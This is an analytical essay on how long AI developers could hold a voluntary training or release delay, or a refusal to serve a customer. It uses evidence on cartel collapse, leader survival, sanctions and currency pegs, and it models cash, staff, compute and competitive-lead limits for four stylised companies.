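δ is what a dollar of profit next period is worth to a company today. A cartel of two companies needs δ to be at least 0.5 to hold, and a cartel of five needs at least 0.8. A company with a 40% chance of closing before the next period can't value next period's dollar at more than 60 cents, so it would cheat in a cartel of five.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and half lasted at least seven. Slightly fewer than one in ten ended within two years. The table gives the cartels' average duration by how they ended.

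| What ended the cartel | Average life |
|---|---|
| Growing sales by outsiders | 6.4 years |
| Cheating by members | 7.7 years |
| An investigation that began in some other way than those below | 8.2 years |
| Evidence that a member gave after authorities caught it in another cartel | 8.8 years |
| A member's request for amnesty | 10.3 years |

Authorities ended almost 80% of these cartels, but often only after a member had lost interest. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, for example, told European officials about a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, but not about another in methylglucamine, a chemical used in medical imaging. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices, and the American company Monsanto had refused to join it, while the two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the whole world market. Anyone looking only at the official endings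 would have concluded that the law had stopped the methionine cartel, although competition had already made it nearly worthless.

Cartels were more likely to break up when at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments, but general interest rates made no clear difference. Levenstein and Suslow give two reasons from earlier theory why one member's financial trouble could end a cartel: a company that expects to close has little to fear from later punishment, and its stronger partners may prefer to cut prices and drive it out. A joint slowdown by AI developers might therefore last only as long as its poorest member could afford it. For example, Anthropic's cash wouldn't do much to sustain a slowdown if OpenAI had to release a new model to raise money.

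Cartels are also vulnerable to producers outside them. Chinese producers increased their share of the world vitamin B6 market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel gave up. A slowdown among American developers would be similarly exposed to competition from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies.

Cartels were less likely to collapse if they had agreed in advance how to compensate members for lost sales, and more likely to collapse if they punished cheating, probably because the punishments were a sign of deeper disagreements. Some European cartels paid a Swiss company called Fides to collect production figures, so that members didn't have to trust one another's word. Outside evaluators could do similar work for AI developers, although research progress is much harder to measure than production.

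*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveyed earlier research and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many broke up in less than a year, though some lasted for decades. These lifespans probably overstate how long agreements between competitors last, since authorities are less likely to notice a cartel that fails in its first few months. New competitors and disputes over how to share the gains ended more cartels than cheating did.

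A joint slowdown would probably be more fragile than a cartel. Cartel members earn more while they keep their agreement, but developers that slow down usually earn less. A developer that cheated might also gain a permanent lead, whereas in the model a cheater gains for only one period. A developer that holds a safety position alone has no agreement for its rivals to break, so we can't use these figures to estimate how long it will hold that position.

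### Leaders and the supporters they can't lose

In selectorate theory, from political science, a leader stays in power by keeping the loyalty of a "winning coalition", the people whose support the leader can't do without. They are part of the selectorate, the larger group with some say in choosing leaders. The coalition may be a few generals and officials in a dictatorship, but is a large share of the voters in a democracy.

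Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, argue that leaders with small coalitions mainly buy loyalty with private rewards, such as money and jobs. Leaders with large coalitions find such rewards too expensive and rely more on policies that benefit everyone. Democratic leaders stay in office about half as long on average as dictators, according to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*.

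Supporters stay loyal partly because a new leader might not need them. A challenger can promise them everything in the first year, but will later choose a permanent coalition from the whole selectorate. If W is the size of the coalition and S the size of the selectorate, each supporter's chance of being in it is W/S. When leaders offer only private rewards, and supporters value them in proportion to their size, the share of revenue a leader must spend to prevent defections is:

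1 / [1 + (δ/(1 − δ))(1 − W/S)]

As before, δ is how much supporters value a reward next year compared with one today. The table uses 0.9.

| Chance of a place under the new leader (W/S) | Share of revenue the leader must spend |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | 100% |

An AI developer's essential supporters include its senior researchers, its chip suppliers and the shareholders who control its votes. A senior researcher who moves to a rival can be fairly sure of a good job for years, whereas a general who joins a coup against a dictator may lose everything. A supplier can rent its chips to someone else when chips are scarce. Researchers and suppliers are both near the bottom of the table, so the developer has to match most of what a competitor would offer them. Anthropic's co-founders are closer to the top because their voting power depends on their arrangement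 with one another, and they would risk that power by helping shareholders overturn the arrangement.

In the theory's terms, pay and shares are private rewards, while most of the benefit of a safety delay goes to the public. The theory therefore predicts that a chief executive who depends on a small group of researchers will put their pay ahead of the delay. This prediction assumes that supporters all want much the same things. The political scientists Gallagher and Hanson object that who belongs to a coalition matters at least as much as its size, and note that some narrow coalitions in East Asia supported rapid development. Similarly, a small group of researchers who joined a company because of safety might insist on a delay that costs them money.

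The statistical evidence for the theory is also disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008) argue in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the main book on the theory used a method that omits factors affecting the results. The effects it attributes to coalition size may partly be effects of democracy itself.

### Oil money and sanctions

If money keeps leaders in power, leaders of countries with more oil should last longer. *Oil and Political Survival* (Andersen and Aslaksen, 2013) tested this on more than 600 periods of rule in up to 152 countries, usually counting a party's time in power rather than one person's. A one-standard-deviation increase in oil production as a share of the economy added about ten months in office on average.

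The effect appeared only in dictatorships and partly democratic countries. Oil made no consistent difference in full democracies, perhaps because elections and other institutions limit what leaders can do with the money. Oil-rich countries may also differ from others in ways that help keep leaders in power, and in some of the tests Andersen and Aslaksen couldn't separate the effect of oil from the effects of monarchy or personal rule.

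By contrast, minerals and diamonds that people can dig up with simple tools were associated with shorter rule. Andersen and Aslaksen suggest that governments control oil because it takes large investments to extract, while their opponents can fund themselves with resources that are easy to take.

AI developers have some resources that rivals can take and some that they can't. Anthropic's cash is like oil, because rivals can't take it. Its researchers' knowledge is more like loose diamonds, because a rival or a start-up can use it as soon as the researchers leave. A developer that raises a lot of money but loses its best people may therefore be weaker than it looks from its accounts.

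Wealth can also attract challengers. Crespo Cuaresma, Oberhofer and Raschky (2008) model a dictator who uses oil revenue to pay off opponents, while a group of "kingmakers" decides whether to replace him. They found support for the model in the history of 106 dictatorships, where the effect of oil depended on its price. A developer that pays its staff in shares is in a similar position when its share price falls.

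Studies of sanctions examine whether leaders survive when a powerful outsider tries to take resources away. Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, found that sanctions made leaders more likely to lose office. But foreign governments may threaten leaders who are already in trouble, which would make sanctions look more effective than they are. Licht (2015), in *Hazards or Hassles*, accounted for this, used better data on how leaders fall, and concluded that sanctions "rarely destabilize their targets".

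Licht's finding fits Anthropic's survival after the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. However, these studies measure how long leaders stay in office, not how long they keep a policy. A president can survive sanctions by giving the foreign government what it wants, and a chief executive can keep investors, staff and suppliers happy by ending a delay. Anthropic's case is informative because the company kept its restrictions as well as its management.

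### Changing a promise without breaking it

A currency peg is a published number, so anyone can see when a government abandons it. But governments sometimes loosen a peg instead, which makes its end harder to date. In August 1993, after a year of crises, European governments kept their exchange-rate system but let their currencies move within much wider limits. The end of a cartel can be even harder to date. When the makers of organic peroxides, which the plastics industry uses, fell out around 1992, two of them thought the cartel had ended and a new one had followed, while a third thought the old cartel had only stopped working well for a while.

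AI developers have much more freedom to weaken a commitment without openly abandoning it. A company that has promised to pause when a model becomes dangerous can change the test, raise the threshold or decide that a new safeguard is good enough. It can also keep a delay while its research teams do more of the delayed work under another name. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause, but a developer that made many small changes might never have to announce anything.

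This freedom makes a sudden collapse less likely. Speculators can attack a peg because they know exactly what the government has promised and what will happen if it fails. Employees and investors can't easily prepare for a developer to abandon a safety position if they don't know what would count as abandoning it. A developer can also weaken the position a little when pressure rises, and so avoid the large losses that would force it to abandon the position completely.

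A vague safety promise is weaker because a developer can quietly redefine it with little damage to its reputation. The developer may therefore give up long before it runs short of cash, chips or staff. Sweden put up with 500% interest rates to defend its currency peg partly because everyone would notice if it failed, and it expected the damage to its reputation to last. A developer could make breaking its promise more damaging by publishing a fixed date or threshold and letting an outside body judge whether it had kept its word, but staff and investors would then also know exactly when to put pressure on it.

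Quiet changes would also distort measurements of how long safety positions last. Suppose ten developers each abandon a position after one year. Five announce the change, while the other five rewrite their positions so vaguely that outsiders count them as in force for two more years. The recorded average would be two years, twice the true figure, and the developers that announced the change would look less committed than those that hid it.

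## Which limit is reached first, by length of delay and kind of developer

Which limit a developer reaches first may depend on how long the delay lasts and what kind of developer it is. Going six weeks without a new model would hardly hurt Google, but going two years without one could ruin a company that has to raise money every year. The limits also affect one another, so a developer that reaches one may soon reach others.

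### How one limit turns into another

People who expect a long delay to fail usually have this chain of events in mind. A rival releases a better model and some customers switch to it. The developer's revenue grows more slowly, so its share price falls. Some employees leave because their shares are worth less, and raising money becomes more expensive. The developer still has to pay for compute, so its cash runs down faster.

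| Link | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A lost lead slows revenue | Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% when its models compared less well with rivals' | Moderate, since prices changed too |
| Slower revenue lowers the company's value | Investors grew wary of OpenAI when its revenue was lower than it had told them | Moderate |
| A lower share price drives staff away | OpenAI's staff had a share sale to protect in 2023 | Weak |
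| A lower share price makes funding more expensive | The company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount | Strong for share sales, weaker for loans |
| Fixed compute bills speed up the loss of cash | Anthropic's contracts | Strong |

Customers can switch suppliers. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported that companies were avoiding long commitments to one model to keep that option. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Anyone can download and run open-weight models.

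It isn't clear how much revenue a developer loses by falling a few months behind. China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The gap may exist because customers pay far more for the very best model, distrust Chinese suppliers, or use Chinese models without paying the companies that made them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models were already widely used across the American economy, which supports the last explanation.

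If a developer has to cut its prices, its value could fall much more sharply than its revenue. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, PitchBook (2026) estimated its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at about 44%. PitchBook calculated that a margin below 35% would make the company worth 70% to 81% less. If costs stayed the same, a price cut of about 14% would reduce the margin to 35%. The projected loss comes from an analyst's model, though, and Anthropic listed at a higher valuation a few months later, after lowering some prices.

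Fixed costs make any loss of revenue harder to absorb. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, privately questioned whether the company could pay for future compute contracts if revenue didn't grow faster, according to a report by The Information that Axios cited.

How far the chain goes depends on how much damage each loss causes in the next round. If every dollar of lost revenue eventually leads to another k dollars of losses, through departures and weaker models, an initial loss L grows to:

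L / (1 − k)

At k = 0.5 the total loss is twice the original loss, and at k = 0.8 it is five times the original. If k is 1 or more, the losses keep growing until something else stops them. Nobody has measured k for an AI developer. Anthropic's weaker third quarter didn't start a collapse, and the company raised a record sum soon afterwards, so k was probably well below 1 then. It could be higher for a company with less cash.

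### How large the leads are

A developer that delays can lose its lead quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives a median stay at the top of about seven weeks since February 2024. A company can lead for longer than any one of its models, because its new model sometimes overtakes its old one, as happened at OpenAI in April 2026.

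Some developers keep competing from much further behind. On Epoch AI's scores, which have wide margins of error, the model Meta released in April 2026 was about four months behind OpenAI's best, and the one xAI released that month was roughly eight months behind. Leading developers are almost level in a ranking based on which answers people prefer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 22 points of one another in March. With a 22-point gap, people would choose the higher-rated model about 53% of the time.

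Estimates of the gap to Chinese and open-weight models vary more. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days before each open-weight model a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The table also includes Epoch AI's averages for open-weight models and for Chinese models, and Barry's estimate for hacking and other cyber skills, from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

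| Models | Time behind the best closed or American models |
|---|---|
| Best Chinese open-weight model, December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, December 3, 2026 | 177 days |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Best open-weight model on cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |

The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared them on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because some developers prepare their models for the public tests. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese gap could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown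 on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

Distillation also means that a leader's delay can slow its followers. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. If American developers stopped releasing new models, Chinese developers would have no better ones to copy. A developer that paused alone would get little of this benefit, because followers could still copy its rivals' models.

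### What a pause would cost

There seems to be no good published estimate of how much a single developer would lose from a long pause. Guthmann (2026) asked in September how much the world would lose for each year of a pause, in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, and had seen no great analysis of even that broader question.

The closest estimate comes from the blogger Bayesian Investor, who modelled a two-year pause enforced by an international agency from 2028. AI developers would immediately lose about 69% of their market value. Large cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, would lose about 34%, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies about 28%. The length of the pause hardly changed these figures. Cloud companies lost 33.7% in a one-year pause and 36.7% in a four-year one. This is because the model assumes AI will progress more slowly under new regulation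 even after the pause, so most of the loss comes from lower expectations for the 2030s.

If only one developer paused, investors wouldn't necessarily expect slower progress across the industry, but the developer's customers could move to a rival that was still improving. The figure for a single company could therefore be higher or lower than 69%.

Assuming that growth stops completely during a delay and then resumes at its old rate gives a rough upper estimate of the lost revenue. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been growing by a factor of 3.4 a year. At that rate, a six-week delay would leave OpenAI's revenue about 13% below where it would have been, and a six-month delay about 46% below. At Anthropic's third-quarter growth rate of 47%, the shortfalls would be about 16% and 54%. Actual losses would probably be much smaller, because existing models also attract new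 customers. The calculation isn't useful for a two-year delay, because nobody can count on such growth lasting that long.

### Four developers and three delays

The comparison below covers delays of six weeks, six months and two years. In each case one developer postpones training its next model, keeps selling its existing ones and gets no help from its rivals. The developers are simplified versions of real ones:

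- a cash-rich listed company like Anthropic, with about $250 billion;
- a loss-making company like OpenAI, with an invented $40 billion in cash, of which it wants to keep $10 billion in reserve;
- a division of a profitable technology group, like Google DeepMind;
- a small laboratory without products, like Safe Superintelligence, with $3 billion and costs of $50 million a month.

Cash would limit the loss-making company first. If a delay meant that its revenue doubled in a year instead of tripling, it would spend $6.25 billion a month more than it earned, and its spare $30 billion would last about five months instead of nine. If the listed company's revenue fell by half over a year, its directors would have to act after 24 months to keep enough money for another year. The technology group can pay for its division out of profits, although even Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI in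 2026, according to Axios. The laboratory loses no sales, and could continue for four years with a year's spending in reserve.

A training delay frees chips, so most of the developers won't run short of compute. The division might, because other parts of the group would want its unused chips. If it could spare 30% of its chips and lost 10% of the original total at each quarterly review, it would reach its limit after nine months.

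For staff losses, the comparison assumes that each developer can lose a quarter of its senior researchers and can't replace those who leave. Published data imply that in a normal year about 7% leave Anthropic, 21% leave OpenAI and 11.7% leave Google DeepMind. The comparison assumes that a delay triples this rate at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose shares depend entirely on AI, and doubles it at DeepMind, which is a division of a larger company. It assumes that the laboratory loses researchers at DeepMind's normal rate even during a delay, because they didn't join expecting a product soon.

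If one developer delays, the government still has other American suppliers, so officials have little reason to intervene. They would have more reason if all the leading American developers stopped and Chinese models caught up. On the estimates above, catching up might take three to seven months.

Investor support limits some developers sooner than others. The listed company needs no new money, and its founders can outvote other shareholders in elections for directors. The loss-making company has to persuade investors to provide more money when its spare cash runs out, and the laboratory has four years before it must do the same. The division depends on the group's managers, who could cut its budget at the next annual review.

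The first two developers start with no lead, level with the best public models, and give up their safety position once they are three months behind, when customers could get similar abilities from a Chinese open-weight model for much less. The division holds out until it is eight months behind, as xAI was in April. This limit doesn't apply to the laboratory, which has no customers to lose.

| Limit | Cash-rich listed company | Loss-making company | Division of a group | Small laboratory |
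|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 24 months | 5 months | Not reached | 48 months |
| Compute | Not reached | Not reached | 9 months | Not reached |
| Staff | 14 months | 5 months | 13 months | 26 months |
| Government support | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Investors or group managers | Not reached | 5 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Lead | 3 months | 3 months | 8 months | Not reached |

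Comparing these times with the three delays gives the first limit in each case.

| Delay | Cash-rich listed company | Loss-making company | Division of a group | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | None | None | None | None |
| Six months | Lead | Lead | None | None |
| Two years | Lead | Lead | Lead | None |

On these assumptions, any of the four developers could sustain a six-week delay. In every case where a developer reaches a limit, the lead is the first one reached, but that result depends on when managers decide they have fallen too far behind. A company can choose to carry on in second or third place, but a shortage of cash eventually forces it to act. The next table shows how the first limit changes for the two developers that depend on AI sales.

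| Changed assumption | Cash-rich listed company | Loss-making company |
|---|---|---|
| They tolerate a gap of seven months | Lead, after 7 months | Cash, staff and investors, after 5 months |
| They accept losing their lead | Staff, after 14 months | Cash, staff and investors, after 5 months |
| They accept it, but departures double again after three months | Staff, after 9 months | Staff, after 4 months |
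| They accept it, and departures don't rise at all | Cash, after 24 months | Cash and investors, after 5 months |
| They accept it, and the loss-making company first raises $50 billion | Staff, after 14 months | Staff, after 5 months |

The loss-making company would reach three limits in the same month, so outsiders would have little chance of telling which one ended the delay. Raising more money wouldn't help it much unless it could also keep its researchers. Which limit the listed company reaches first depends most on how its staff react, and the evidence on that is among the weakest in this analysis.

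If the division accepted losing its lead, it would reach its compute limit first, after nine months, but the group could remove that limit by letting the division keep its chips. The laboratory lasts longest because it gives up the least, but it has so few researchers that its delay could end much earlier if several of them left together.

Two years is far longer than any delay a leading developer has proposed undertaking alone. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he supports a slower pace.

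### Delaying training and delaying a release

A company that delays a release can still have its staff use the finished model to write code, run experiments and help build the next one, whereas a company that delays training has only its older models.

Suppose a company plans to start training a model in November and release it in March, after four months of training and testing. Customers get the model in mid-April if the company starts six weeks late, or if it starts on time but holds the finished model back for six weeks. The lost sales are the same, but if the company holds back a finished model, it has used that model for its own research since March, and work on the next one isn't late.

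Public scores can make a developer look further behind than it is. On Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic came within a fraction of a point of OpenAI's April model only in June 2026, when it released Fable. But Fable was a version of Mythos, and Anthropic had kept its Mythos-class models from the public since February, so it was probably ahead while its public scores trailed. Raschka similarly warns that developers may have reached high scores earlier with private models.

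Which limit is reached first depends on whether the developer delays release or training. A release delay reduces sales and worries investors from the first day, but does little harm to the company's research. A training delay sets research back immediately, but has almost no effect on sales until the new model would have come out, which may be months away. The loss-making company would be more likely to abandon a six-month release delay for lack of money than because it had lost its technical lead. A release delay also stops rivals from distilling the new model, though it loses much of its purpose if a rival offers the same dangerous abilities.

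For the same reason, a release delay protects the public less if the danger comes from AI speeding up AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies wait at least nine months after training a model before using it for AI research, much longer than the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying. Under this proposal, customers would get new models before the company's own researchers could use them for that work.

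A training delay helps a developer financially in one way, by freeing chips to serve customers. One version of the AI Futures Project's plan would require developers to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Anthropic seems to spend at most a quarter of its compute on customers, so under this plan it would have nearly three times as much capacity to sell. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If Anthropic could sell all that capacity at its current prices, a training delay might even raise its revenue at first. But it would probably have to lower its prices to find enough customers, especially as its models aged.

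Outsiders would find it hard to check what a company did with the chips freed by a pause. The AI Futures Project warns that a company could use its existing models to generate training data during the pause and train on it later. A developer that did this would have delayed its progress by less than the length of the pause.

### Refusing a customer

The limits are reached in a different order when a developer refuses a customer, because a refusal frees some compute and doesn't slow the developer's research or drive other customers to a better model. The table assumes that the customer provides 5% of each developer's AI revenue and uses third-quarter sales for Anthropic and OpenAI.

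| Developer | Direct cost in a year | Likely first limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-rich listed company | $3.4 billion, or 1.4% of its cash | Government, if the customer is a government that can put pressure on suppliers |
| Loss-making company | $2 billion, or about 4% more than it already burns | Investors, at the next funding round |
| Division of a group | Small compared with the group's profits | The group's managers, if the customer also buys other products |
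| Small laboratory | None | None, since it has no customers to refuse |

A private customer can do little except leave, so a developer could probably refuse one for years. A government can do much more damage, as the Pentagon's attempt to cut Anthropic off from its suppliers showed. A loss-making developer is more exposed than its small direct cost suggests, because new investors may not want to fund a company that a government is trying to punish.

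A developer that delays training falls further behind every month, while one that refuses a customer loses roughly the same amount each year. If the rest of its business grows, that loss becomes easier to afford. A company that survives the first few months of refusing a powerful customer may therefore be able to keep refusing almost indefinitely, unless the government finds a new way to punish it.
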